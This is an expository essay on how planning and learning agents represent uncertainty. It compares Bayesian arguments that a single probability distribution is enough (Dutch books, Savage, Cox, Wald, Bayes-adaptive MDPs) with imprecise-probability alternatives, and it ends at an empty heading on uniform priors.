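# Is Probability Enough? Precise, Imprecise and Possibilistic Uncertainty in Planning and Learning Agents

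## What a planning agent can be uncertain about

Decision-making under uncertainty is the part of artificial intelligence that studies agents, such as robots or self-driving cars, that must act without being sure what will happen. Researchers usually describe an agent's uncertainty with probabilities, such as a one-in-ten chance that a wheel slips or a one-in-five chance that a sensor misreads. The agent then picks the course of action with the best average result. Critics argue that a single probability distribution doesn't show which chances the agent knows well and which somebody guessed, and they have proposed several replacements. Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, reply that no replacement is needed.

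### Planning with known chances

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ that gives the expected immediate reward. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

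Their small example is a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with a goal in cell 3. A robot can try to go east or west. The move works with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot goes the opposite way, and if a wall blocks it, it stays put. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, given what the agent has seen. In an MDP the agent sees the state, so a policy can assign an action to each cell. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, $G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The robot's moves are unreliable, so the return is random, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected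 return. Kevin Murphy's textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as an instance of the older principle of maximum expected utility.

The value $V^*(s)$ of a state is the expected return of the best policy from that state on. The Bellman equation ties each value to its neighbours:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big)$$

In cell 2, going east earns an immediate reward of 0.9 on average, plus $0.9 \times 0.1 \times V^*(1)$ for the case in which the robot slips back to cell 1. Solving this together with the equations for the other cells gives values of about 0.87 for cell 1, 0.98 for cell 2 and 0.99 for cell 4. Going west from cell 2 would be worth only about 0.81, so the best policy is to go east from cells 1 and 2 and west from cell 4. For larger problems, a computer can start with a value of 0 everywhere and apply the equation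 repeatedly until the values settle. In the corridor, the value of cell 1 rises from 0 to 0.73, then to 0.79, and on towards 0.87.

The number 0.9 represents all of the robot's uncertainty here, and the planner takes that number as given. Kaelbling and colleagues explicitly pose the problem as finding the best behaviour from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics".

### Planning with unreliable sensors

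An agent often cannot see which state it is in. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that detects obstacles through a noisy sensor. If the robot trusts every reading, it may eventually make a disastrous decision. It can instead keep a probability that an obstacle is there and revise it by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the current probability of each possibility by the probability of the reading under that possibility, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

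Suppose the sensor is right four times in five, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that something blocks its path. One alarm raises that probability only to 0.5, because a true alarm ($0.2 \times 0.8$) and a false alarm ($0.8 \times 0.2$) were equally likely. A second alarm raises it to 0.8 and a third to 0.94, if the sensor's errors are independent.

The partially observable MDP, or POMDP, builds this kind of reasoning into the planning problem. It adds to the MDP a set of observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. In place of the state, the agent works with a belief state $b$, a probability distribution over states. After each action and observation it computes a new one:

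$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o) \sum_s T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor $O$ multiplies it by the probability of the agent's observation in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with the corridor example. The robot can now tell only whether it has reached the goal, and it starts with a probability of one third for each of the other three cells (1, 2 and 4). After it tries to go east and does not find the goal, these probabilities become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second failed attempt, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The two failures are good evidence that the robot is against the east wall. It should now go west, which reaches the goal on the next step with probability 0.68, compared with 0.22 for going east.

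Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a correctly computed belief state summarises the whole history, so no further detail of past actions and observations would raise the agent's expected reward. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation still applies. An agent following the best policy will sometimes stop to read a sign or look for a landmark, without needing a special rule, whenever the information is worth more than the delay. However, Badings and colleagues note that a planner can find the best policy for an ordinary MDP efficiently, whereas the problem is undecidable for POMDPs in general, so practical methods use approximations.

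The hidden part of a POMDP can be either a location or an unknown parameter of the model, such as the 0.9 in the corridor. When it is a parameter, the agent's belief about it is a distribution over models.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Badings and colleagues use the example of an autonomous car to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, and more data does not remove it. For example, the same force applied to the car several times will not produce the same velocity each time, because of many small effects that nobody can determine accurately enough. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The engineers might know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1050 kg. The mass is the same in every run, and a better weighing would narrow that range.

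The two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. A transition probability describes chance, but an engineer who has estimated it from a few trials is also uncertain about the probability. The obstacle sensor shows how much an error in such an estimate can matter. If the sensor is right only three times in five, the same correct arithmetic gives an obstacle probability of 0.46 after three alarms in a row, not 0.94.

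Whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic depends on the model. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. Agrell, Dahl and Hafver (2021), in *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins*, observe that uncertainty about a coin toss is epistemic for someone who imagines a physical model detailed enough to predict the result. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show the same dependence with a classifier. With one feature per object, two classes overlap and some errors look like pure chance. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes the apparent chance, but it raises the learner's epistemic uncertainty, because the model is harder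 to fit and needs more data. Likewise, the car's run-to-run variation would shrink in a model that tracked wind and road surface.

Some error persists because the chosen family of models is too simple. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes a disagreement over how to classify this error. One school counts it as aleatoric because no amount of data removes it while the family stays fixed. Another rejects that label because a better family would remove it.

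Young (2026) concludes in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data the agent can collect. Young's example has two regions, and all the training data comes from the first, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In the second, a hidden bit fixes the outcome, and data from the first region carries no information about that bit. A learner stays maximally uncertain about outcomes in the second region however much data it collects in the first, but a single observation in the second removes the uncertainty completely. If a small share of the data comes from the second region, the amount of data the learner needs is inversely proportional to that share. An agent that must plan from a fixed log of past experience may therefore remain uncertain about something that an agent free to explore could learn from one observation.

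The distinction between chance and ignorance can still be useful, but the line between them moves whenever the modeller changes the model. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to use probabilities for chance and another formalism for ignorance.

### The claim in dispute

The disputed claim is that one probability distribution, whether over outcomes, hidden states or entire models, can adequately represent the uncertainty of every agent that must act, whatever its evidence. A distribution is adequate if it captures everything in the agent's evidence that is relevant to its choice, and if maximising expected return under it is a reasonable way to choose. Everyone accepts that one distribution is often adequate, but some doubt that it always is.

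Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an argument that Bayesians often make about someone who must guess how a coin will land, and then whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric and the uncertainty about the word is epistemic, but the difference doesn't matter to a person who must answer immediately and finds both answers equally likely. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply that agents can sometimes decline to answer, wait, or look the word up.

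That reply is a stronger objection to a classifier that outputs one label and stops than to a POMDP, where looking something up is one more action and the planner already calculates whether it is worthwhile. So the option of waiting does not refute the use of a single distribution. A critic has to show that something is wrong with the distribution the planner uses, and people tend to confuse three complaints about it that call for different remedies.

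One objection to relying on probability alone is that it cannot express ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of completely unknown bias. Averaging over the unknown coin's possible biases gives heads a probability of 1/2, the same as for the fair coin, although, as the statistician Ronald Fisher remarked, these are "quite different states of knowledge". Spreading probability evenly also introduces an assumption. Suppose a cube's side is between 1 and 2 cm. An even spread over the side gives a probability of 0.65 that the volume is below 4.5 cubic centimetres, while an even spread over the volume, which runs from 1 to 8, gives 0.5. Someone who knows only the range of the side also knows only the range of the volume, but no distribution is even over both. This objection concerns what probability can express, so it would stand even if probabilities took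 no effort to obtain. Its strength depends on whether a distribution over the coin's possible biases, which does distinguish the two coins, counts as an answer.

A different complaint is that the numbers are not available, even if a distribution over the car's mass would express the engineers' uncertainty perfectly well. If the engineers know only that the mass is between 950 and 1050 kg, Badings and colleagues see no logical justification for reasoning about how probable each value is, though they accept the Bayesian treatment where such likelihoods are known. The number of probabilities needed also grows quickly with the size of the problem. An MDP with 100 states and 10 actions can require 99,000 separate transition probabilities. The remedy for this complaint would be a formalism that requires less information.

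The last complaint is that the agent has a distribution but its numbers are wrong, because they come from limited data. Badings and colleagues warn that the best policy is usually highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. Suppose a robot must choose between a safe route worth 0.85 and a shortcut worth 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The shortcut works 80 per cent of the time, so the safe route is better. In ten trial runs, however, the shortcut has a 0.38 probability of succeeding at least nine times, and a planner that takes the observed frequency at face value will then choose it. A Bayesian can accept all of this as a criticism of careless estimates and not of probability.

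More trials would gradually correct the robot's estimate, but they wouldn't answer the objection that no distribution can express ignorance. Using a uniform distribution by default supplies the missing numbers but raises the problem of the cube.

Alternatives to a single probability distribution differ in how much of probability theory they keep. Possibility theory represents the agent's ignorance without probability, by grading outcomes from impossible to fully possible. Belief functions measure how far the evidence supports an event, and the support for an event and for its negation can sum to less than 1. Imprecise probability keeps probability but represents the agent's uncertainty with a credal set, a set of distributions that the agent does not rule out. Robust planners replace the exact transition probabilities in an MDP with sets of distributions and commonly choose the policy that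 does best in the worst case.

Bayesians hold that a single probability distribution is enough. Agrell and colleagues use probability for both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, though they list intervals, possibility theory and evidence theory (the theory of belief functions) as alternatives for the epistemic part. In *In Defense of Probability* (1985), Cheeseman describes probability as "a measure of belief in a proposition given particular evidence" and argues more bluntly that the difficulties that led others to invent new theories "exist only in the minds of their inventors".

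## The Bayesian case that probability is enough

Cheeseman was addressing AI researchers who were inventing new ways to handle uncertainty, and the statistician Dennis Lindley soon joined him in defending probability. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) argued that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty. He challenged these researchers to find anything that fuzzy logic (in which a statement can be partly true), belief functions or any other scheme could do that probability could not do better. In *The philosophy of statistics*, Lindley (2000) based this view on a long series of proofs that uncertainties can combine only by the rules of probability.

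The best-known proofs come from Bruno de Finetti, Leonard Savage and Richard Cox, and Abraham Wald added a related result about policies. All four start from a few modest requirements and conclude that a reasonable agent has a single probability distribution, or at least acts as though it had one. A critic must reject one of the requirements or show that the conclusion is weaker than it looks.

### Prices that guarantee a loss

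De Finetti treated a degree of belief as a price. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) describes his game. The agent names a price for a ticket that pays 1 if a proposition is true and nothing if it is false. At that price, an opponent then either buys the ticket from the agent or makes the agent buy it.

Suppose a robot prices a ticket on "there is an obstacle" at 0.60 and a ticket on "the path is clear" at 0.50, and an opponent makes it buy both.

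| Ticket the robot buys | Price | Net result if there is an obstacle | Net result if the path is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1 if there is an obstacle | 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Pays 1 if the path is clear | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Both | 1.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The robot has paid 1.10 for tickets that together return exactly 1, so it loses 0.10. If its prices had added up to 0.90, the opponent would have bought both tickets and the robot would again have lost 0.10. An opponent can guarantee a profit in this way against any set of prices that breaks the axioms of probability. The axioms require that no price is below 0, that a bet on a certainty is priced at 1, and that the price of a bet on either of two incompatible propositions is the sum of their separate prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (a "Dutch book" is a set of bets that guarantees a loss)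 also reports the converse, proved independently by Lehman and Kemeny in 1955, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss if the prices obey the axioms.

De Finetti and, before him, Frank Ramsey both saw the loss as a sign of inconsistency. The robot values a certain 1 at 1 when it is offered whole and at 1.10 when it is offered in two pieces. That would be a fault even if the robot refused to bet, never met such an opponent, or met one who took the other side of each bet and handed it a certain gain.

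Critics who favour imprecise probability accept this but reject de Finetti's earlier assumption that an agent unwilling to buy a ticket at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* traces the objection to C. A. B. Smith in 1961 and to Peter Walley, who built a full theory on it thirty years later. Suppose the robot will pay at most 0.30 for either ticket and will sell either for no less than 0.70. If it buys both, it pays at most 0.60 for a certain return of 1. If it sells both, it collects at least 1.40 and owes 1, so nobody can guarantee it a loss. These prices correspond to the set of all distributions that give the obstacle a probability between 0.30 and 0.70. In general, buying prices satisfy the weakened version of de Finetti's conditions exactly when they are the lowest expected values across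 some set of distributions. Without the assumption of a single price, de Finetti's argument supports credal sets just as well as single distributions.

A Bayesian can answer that a robot facing a possible obstacle cannot decline to bet, because waiting is also an action with consequences. This is true, but it shows only that the robot must choose something, not that its choice is based on a single probability.

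### Preferences over actions

Savage's argument, from his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, does not need an opponent or any money. He started from an agent's preferences between acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If the preferences satisfy his axioms, there are a probability distribution $p$ over states and a utility function $u$ over consequences such that the agent prefers act $f$ to act $g$ exactly when

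$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) > \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s))$$

The distribution is unique, and the utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. (The sum becomes an integral when there are infinitely many states, as Savage's axioms require.)

*Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) sets out the axioms that matter most in the dispute. One requires the agent's preferences to be transitive and complete, where completeness means that for any two acts the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Another is the sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts cannot depend on what happens in states where they have the same result. Suppose a delivery robot is choosing between the stairs and the lift, and it earns nothing by either route if the building is shut. Its preference should stay the same if it would instead earn 10 by either route when the building is shut.

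Savage derives an agent's probabilities from its choices between bets. An agent that would rather stake a prize on an obstacle than on rain thinks the obstacle more probable, and a further axiom ensures that this preference does not depend on the size of the prize. To get numbers, Savage let the agent compare each event with events that can be made as improbable as necessary, such as particular sequences of fair coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences. If the agent would rather bet on the obstacle than on any 204 of those sequences, but would rather bet on any 205 of them than on the obstacle, its probability for the obstacle is within a thousandth of 0.2.

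Many critics think completeness demands too much. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), distinguishes indifference from indecision. An indifferent agent has concluded that two options are equally good, while an undecided agent has reached no conclusion. A small bonus added to one option should lead an indifferent agent to choose it, but someone undecided between two routes of uncertain safety may remain undecided after one becomes slightly shorter. Kaplan thinks completeness is the wrong ideal, not just one that is too hard for humans, because an agent that forms precise preferences on thin evidence is "not giving evidence its due".

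Other critics keep completeness and drop the sure-thing principle, which Hill points out is an alternative to dropping completeness. An agent that prefers one act to another only when every distribution in its credal set agrees keeps the sure-thing principle but leaves some pairs of acts unranked. An agent that ranks acts by their worst expected utility over the set can rank every pair but violates the sure-thing principle, as do many people in experiments where they bet on urns of unknown composition. Bayesians reply that either departure causes problems for an agent that has to make several choices in a row.

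### Degrees of plausibility

Cheeseman relied mostly on Cox, and later called Cox's theorem the "strongest argument" for standard probability. In 1946 Cox, a physicist, wanted to extend ordinary logic to statements whose truth is uncertain. Halpern (2011) states Cox's premises in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*. The plausibility of $V$ given $U$ is a real number, $\mathrm{Bel}(V|U)$. The plausibility of "not $V$" depends only on that of $V$. The plausibility of "$V$ and $V'$" depends only on that of $V$ and that of $V'$ given $V$, through some smooth function $F$. Cox concluded that every such system is probability on another scale, as odds are, and that converting it to the ordinary scale turns $F$ into multiplication.

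The central step concerns three statements. An agent can work out the plausibility that all three are true by combining the first two and then adding the third, or by combining the last two and then adding the first. The answers have to agree, so

$$F(x, F(y,z)) = F(F(x,y), z)$$

Cox showed that a smooth function with this property, called associativity, becomes multiplication after a change of scale. Cheeseman concluded that any formalism that measures plausibility with a real number is either equivalent to probability or violates a requirement its inventor ought to accept.

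Halpern found a gap in the argument about three statements. It establishes associativity only for values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ that occur together in the agent's beliefs, and an agent with finitely many states has only finitely many of those. His counterexample has twelve states in four groups of three. Beliefs come from numerical weights, except that when the agent conditions on an event containing the whole of the last group, Halpern moves a tiny weight $\delta$ from one state in that group to another. The function $F$ must then return $(3-\delta)/19$ when it combines 3/5 with 5/19, and 3/19 when it combines 3/11 with 11/19. Both are ways of chaining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, so an associative $F$ would have to give the same answer for both. No associative $F$ therefore fits these beliefs, and no conversion turns them into probabilities, even though $F$ can meet any smoothness requirement.

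In a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern conceded that Cox had openly assumed associativity for all values in his first paper, but he thought this made the theorem less compelling because the proof relies heavily on the assumption. He also listed ways to repair the theorem. One is to suppose that the agent could always add irrelevant propositions, such as coin tosses, until its beliefs fill the whole scale. Another is to require a single $F$ for all possible problems. Terenin and Draper require that any theory able to handle an event can also handle a repetition of it, which lets them cover a pair of ordinary dice, unlike most earlier correct proofs. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) reaches a similar result for finite problems from requirements that each preserve some property of ordinary logic.

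These repairs seem good enough for someone designing a general-purpose reasoner, who would want one rule for combining beliefs in every problem anyway. But they don't repair the first premise. Halpern notes that real-valued plausibility already makes any two beliefs comparable, so a critic who rejects completeness in Savage will reject it here too. Belief functions also violate the premise about negation, since an agent with no evidence about an obstacle may have zero support for both "obstacle" and "clear".

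### Policies that no other policy beats

In the 1940s Wald asked which policies are worth considering when an agent doesn't know which of several models is true. One policy dominates another if its expected return is at least as high under every model and higher under at least one. Wald's complete class theorem shows that every undominated policy maximises expected return for some prior, a probability distribution over the models. The theorem needs technical conditions, which hold if there are finitely many models and policies and the agent may randomise between policies.

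Suppose a shortcut is open either 95 per cent of the time or 60 per cent, and the robot does not know which. The shortcut is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if not, the safe route is worth 0.85, and a long detour is worth 0.80. The safe route dominates the detour. Neither the shortcut nor the safe route dominates the other, and each is the best choice for some prior. The shortcut is best if the robot's probability for the 95 per cent model is above about 0.71, and the safe route is best if it is below. A robust planner that picks the safe route for its better worst case (0.85 against 0.60) therefore makes the same choice as a Bayesian with a pessimistic prior.

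Critics object to what Bayesians infer from Wald's theorem, since few would defend a dominated policy. The theorem covers one decision problem at a time, and the prior that justifies a policy can change with the problem. Suppose the same planner must choose between 0.10 for certain and a contract that pays 1 if the shortcut is blocked. The contract's expected value is 0.05 under the favourable model and 0.40 under the other, so a worst-case planner takes the 0.10. A Bayesian would do so only if they gave the favourable model a probability above 0.86, and no single prior fits both this choice and the planner's earlier one.

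The Bayesian has a good answer here. The two cautious choices together earn 0.95 under either model, whereas the shortcut plus the contract would earn 1.00 under either. A worst-case planner can avoid that loss by considering both decisions at once, but this requires knowing in advance which decisions belong together.

Even if accepted, the four arguments show only that a reasonable agent has some probability distribution, not where it should get one. Davis's *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* makes a related point about AI: the theorems of Cox and de Finetti establish that a probabilistic model exists, but not that a useful one does.

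### Ignorance as a distribution over models

The standard answer to the charge that a probability cannot express ignorance is that the agent should have a distribution over models as well as over outcomes. Suppose the agent spreads its belief about the coin of unknown bias evenly from 0 to 1. Two heads in a row then have a probability of 1/3 with that coin and 1/4 with the fair one, because a first head is evidence that the unknown coin favours heads. So the two states of knowledge do differ within probability theory, although not in the probability of heads on a single toss, which is 1/2 for both coins.

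Cheeseman illustrates this with a black box that prints decimal digits. Someone who knows nothing else about the box gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.1. After 10,000 digits in no noticeable order, with each digit appearing 1,000 times, the probability is still 0.1, but the next few digits could now change it much less. Cheeseman measures this by the standard deviation of the belief about the probability, which is large at the start and about 0.003 after the 10,000 digits.

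He adds that the extra information matters when an agent can gather more evidence before deciding, because the agent then also needs to know how informative that evidence is likely to be. If the agent has to decide now, it reaches the same decision from the mean alone as from the whole distribution, so one number is enough. He thinks a formalism that always carries two numbers, as belief functions do, is often excessive and sometimes insufficient.

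Bayesians usually describe belief about the probability of a binary event with a Beta distribution. $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ has mean $a/(a+b)$. It becomes $\text{Beta}(a+1,b)$ after one success and $\text{Beta}(a,b+1)$ after one failure. $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ spreads belief evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1. $\text{Beta}(100,100)$ has the same mean of 0.5 but is concentrated around it, as if the agent had started from $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ and seen 99 successes and 99 failures.

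If the agent is unsure which Beta distribution to use, it can also put a distribution over $a$ and $b$, called a hierarchical prior. In a warehouse with twenty robot grippers, for example, if the first five each succeed about nine times in ten, the planner can expect roughly the same of the sixth before trying it. If the five differ widely, the planner remains unsure about the sixth. With a separate, independent prior for each gripper, results from the first five wouldn't change the planner's estimate for the sixth.

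The top level of the hierarchy is still one precise distribution, and a critic can ask what justifies it. Adding another level raises the same question about the new level. The levels also average out to a single probability for each event, however many there are, so the agent's ignorance can affect its actions only through what it expects to learn.

### Planning to learn

In the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Michael Duff developed in a 2002 thesis, the planner takes that expected learning into account. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, define its state as a pair $(s,b)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state and $b$ is the agent's belief, a distribution over possible MDPs. An action changes both. The Bellman equation becomes

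$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big( r_b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_b(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s',b') \Big)$$

Here $r_b$ and $P_b$ are the expected reward and the probability of the next state, averaged over the MDPs in $b$, and $b'$ is the belief after the agent updates on the result. If rewards are also uncertain, the equation averages over the possible rewards too, since each leads to its own $b'$. As in a POMDP, an action's value includes the benefit of any useful information it provides, because the value of the next state depends on $b'$.

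An agent has two pulls on a gambling machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability whose mean is 0.5. Pulling the known arm twice has an expected payoff of 1.10.

Suppose the agent's belief about the unknown arm is $\text{Beta}(1,1)$ and it tries that arm first. The pull is worth 0.5 on average. If it pays, the mean rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls the same arm again. If it doesn't pay, the mean falls to 1/3 and the agent switches to the known arm. The total is

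$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.667 + 0.5 \times 0.55 \approx 1.108$$

which is slightly better than 1.10. With $\text{Beta}(100,100)$, a success raises the mean only to 0.502, so the agent would switch to the known arm whatever happened. Trying the unknown arm first is then worth $0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05$, and the agent should pull the known arm both times.

The mean is 0.5 in both cases, yet the best first action differs, so the agent does account for how little it knows, using only probability. How much this matters depends on how long the agent has to use what it learns. With $\text{Beta}(2,2)$ and two pulls, trying the unknown arm first has an expected total reward of 1.075, less than the 1.10 from pulling the known arm both times. With three pulls, trying the unknown arm first is slightly better, at 1.66 against 1.65 for the known arm throughout.

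On the last pull, the agent has no later choices that learning could improve, so only the mean matters. An agent offered a single pull therefore takes the known arm under either belief. If the known arm also paid with probability 0.5, the agent would be indifferent between an arm it knew thoroughly and one it knew nothing about. Hill reports the complaint that Bayesianism gives the amount of evidence no role in choice. In the two-arm example, the amount of evidence decides the first pull, so the complaint is too strong, but it is correct about the last pull.

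Critics may also object that ignorance can only make an arm more attractive in this example, because the agent can abandon an arm that performs badly. Someone who thinks an agent should give up some expected return to avoid unknown chances wants ignorance to make an arm less attractive, and a distribution over models does not do this. Lindley and Cheeseman would see no reason to want it. If two options have the same expected return and no later choice depends on the result, they would ask what the agent gains by accepting a lower return to avoid one of them.

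### Approximations and their results

Exact planning of this kind is rarely possible. Every new observation produces a new belief, and the planner has to consider every belief it might reach. A problem with five states and two actions can have ten combinations of action and next state at each step, which gives ten billion sequences over ten steps. Many of these sequences lead to the same belief, but Ma and Lee note that the set of state–belief pairs is typically still too large to enumerate.

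In a simple approximation, the mean MDP, the agent averages over its current belief, plans as if that belief would never change, and replans after each observation. This ignores the value of learning, so in the two-arm example the agent would compare 0.55 with 0.5 and pull the known arm every time, even if it had a thousand pulls.

Ma and Lee's algorithm, EUBRL, puts a reason to explore back into the mean MDP by changing the reward:

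$$r(s,a) = (1-P_U)\, r_b(s,a) + P_U\, \mathcal{E}_b(s,a)$$

The term $\mathcal{E}_b$ measures epistemic uncertainty about an action's results, for example by the variance across the models in the agent's belief. $P_U$ is that uncertainty divided by its maximum. At first the agent mostly chooses actions whose results are uncertain, and as its uncertainty shrinks it turns to collecting reward. Earlier methods usually added an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward. Ma and Lee instead give that estimate less weight while it is unreliable.

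They compared EUBRL with other methods on two small standard problems, averaging over 500 runs of 1,000 steps. Chain has five states and unreliable actions. Loop has two circuits, one of which gives twice the reward of the other. The table shows the average total reward for some of the methods.

| Method | How it explores | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | Reward shifts towards uncertainty | 3473 | 395 |
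| VBRB | Bonus from the variance of the belief | 3465 | – |
| MBIE-EB | Non-Bayesian bonus for rarely tried actions | 3462 | – |
| PSRL | Draws one model from the belief and acts on it | 3158 | 377 |
| RMAX | Non-Bayesian; assumes the best about unfamiliar actions | 3090 | 394 |
| Mean MDP | No special exploration | 3078 | 233 |

The mean MDP's poor result on Loop shows how much reward an agent can lose by ignoring the value of learning. A lap takes five steps, so the better circuit yields at most 400 in a run and the worse one 200, and a score of 233 suggests that the agent usually took the worse one. The table is weaker evidence for the Bayesian approach in general. EUBRL's standard error on Chain is 16, so its lead of 8 over VBRB and 11 over MBIE-EB could easily be due to chance, and on Loop it beats the non-Bayesian RMAX by only one point.

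EUBRL did better on larger problems with rare rewards. DeepSea is a square grid with its main reward in the far corner. An agent that explores it at random may need exponentially more data as the grid grows. In a version with random rewards and movements, EUBRL with a prior that encouraged exploration solved the task in all 20 runs at each size. On LazyChain, a long corridor with a small prize at one end and a larger one at the other, Ma and Lee also tried a prior that shares what the agent learns about movement across all states. With this prior, the agent needed fewer steps and succeeded more often. Bayesians claim this kind of benefit for building knowledge into a prior.

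Ma and Lee also prove a guarantee. Regret is the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best policy over $T$ steps. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, EUBRL's regret is with high probability at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per step therefore goes to zero, and for large $T$ no algorithm can guarantee a substantially better rate. The guarantee holds for a broad class of priors, provided that the designer scales the uncertainty term suitably.

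The algorithm can fail permanently if both the scaling and the prior are wrong. Ma and Lee construct a two-armed problem in which the agent's prior is wrong but has little uncertainty, so the agent has little reason to explore and is likely to keep choosing the worse arm indefinitely. The two-pull agent with the $\text{Beta}(100,100)$ belief has the same weakness on a small scale. Even if the unknown arm gives a reward nine times in ten, the agent pulls the known arm twice and never finds out.

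## The case for sets of probabilities

The agent with the $\text{Beta}(100,100)$ belief failed because it started out more confident than its evidence justified. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley argued that an agent with thin evidence should keep every distribution that the evidence leaves open rather than settle on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes Levi, who described refusing to name a number as "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary. On his view, the agent has no exact degree of belief that introspection could find.

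### Sets, bounds and prices

The lower and upper probabilities of an event $A$ are the smallest and largest values that the distributions in the agent's credal set $\mathcal{M}$ give it:

$$\underline{P}(A)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{M}} p(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{M}} p(A)$$

The lower probability $\underline{P}$ and the upper probability $\overline{P}$ are linked by $\overline{P}(A) = 1-\underline{P}(\text{not } A)$. A Bayesian's set contains one distribution. An agent that knows nothing has a set containing every distribution, so the probability of any uncertain event ranges from 0 to 1.

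Sets can arise even when an agent knows some probabilities exactly. Suppose each of a robot's two grippers fails on one day in ten, and nobody has recorded whether they tend to fail together. The probability that both fail today could be anything from 0, if they never fail on the same day, to 0.1, if they always do. A single distribution must assign this probability a single value, and the common assumption of independence gives 0.01.

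Walley interpreted the bounds as the agent's highest buying price and lowest selling price for a ticket on $A$, like the 0.30 and 0.70 in the reply to de Finetti. For any gamble, the smallest expected value is the highest buying price and the largest is the lowest selling price.

Walley also required the prices to fit together, a condition called coherence, which is stricter than avoiding a guaranteed loss. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, gives an example with three outcomes, such as three rooms where a parcel might be. The agent will pay 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for tickets on rooms 1, 2 and 3, and 0.6 for a ticket on any pair of rooms. These prices don't expose it to a guaranteed loss, but they don't fit together. The price for rooms 1 and 2 together implies that room 3 has a probability of at most 0.4, and the price for rooms 1 and 3 implies the same for room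 2. Room 1 must then have a probability of at least 0.2, so the agent should be willing to pay 0.2 for that ticket rather than 0.1. Correcting prices in this way is called natural extension.

The set contains more information than its bounds. For a coin of unknown bias, heads and tails each have a probability between 0 and 1, but in every distribution in the set the two add up to 1. An agent that kept only the two intervals would lose that constraint.

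Levi also thought a credal set should be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, because he saw the averages as possible ways to settle a conflict between them. This is awkward because averaging two distributions can destroy an independence that holds in both. Suppose two doors are open or closed independently of each other, and the agent can't tell whether each is open with probability 1/3 or each with probability 2/3. In the equal average of the two distributions, each door is open with probability 1/2, but both are open with probability 5/18 rather than the 1/4 that independence requires. Convexity therefore adds a distribution in which the doors are not independent, although the agent was sure that they were.

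To learn from an observation, the agent updates every member of the set by Bayes' rule and discards any member that gave the observation a probability of zero. Take the obstacle sensor that is right four times in five, and suppose the robot's initial probability for an obstacle is between 0.1 and 0.4. One alarm changes the range to 0.31–0.73, which is wider than before, because the alarm moves the middling probabilities more than the low ones. After three alarms it is 0.88–0.98. (In some problems the range widens whatever the agent observes, an effect called dilation.)

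### Uniform priors

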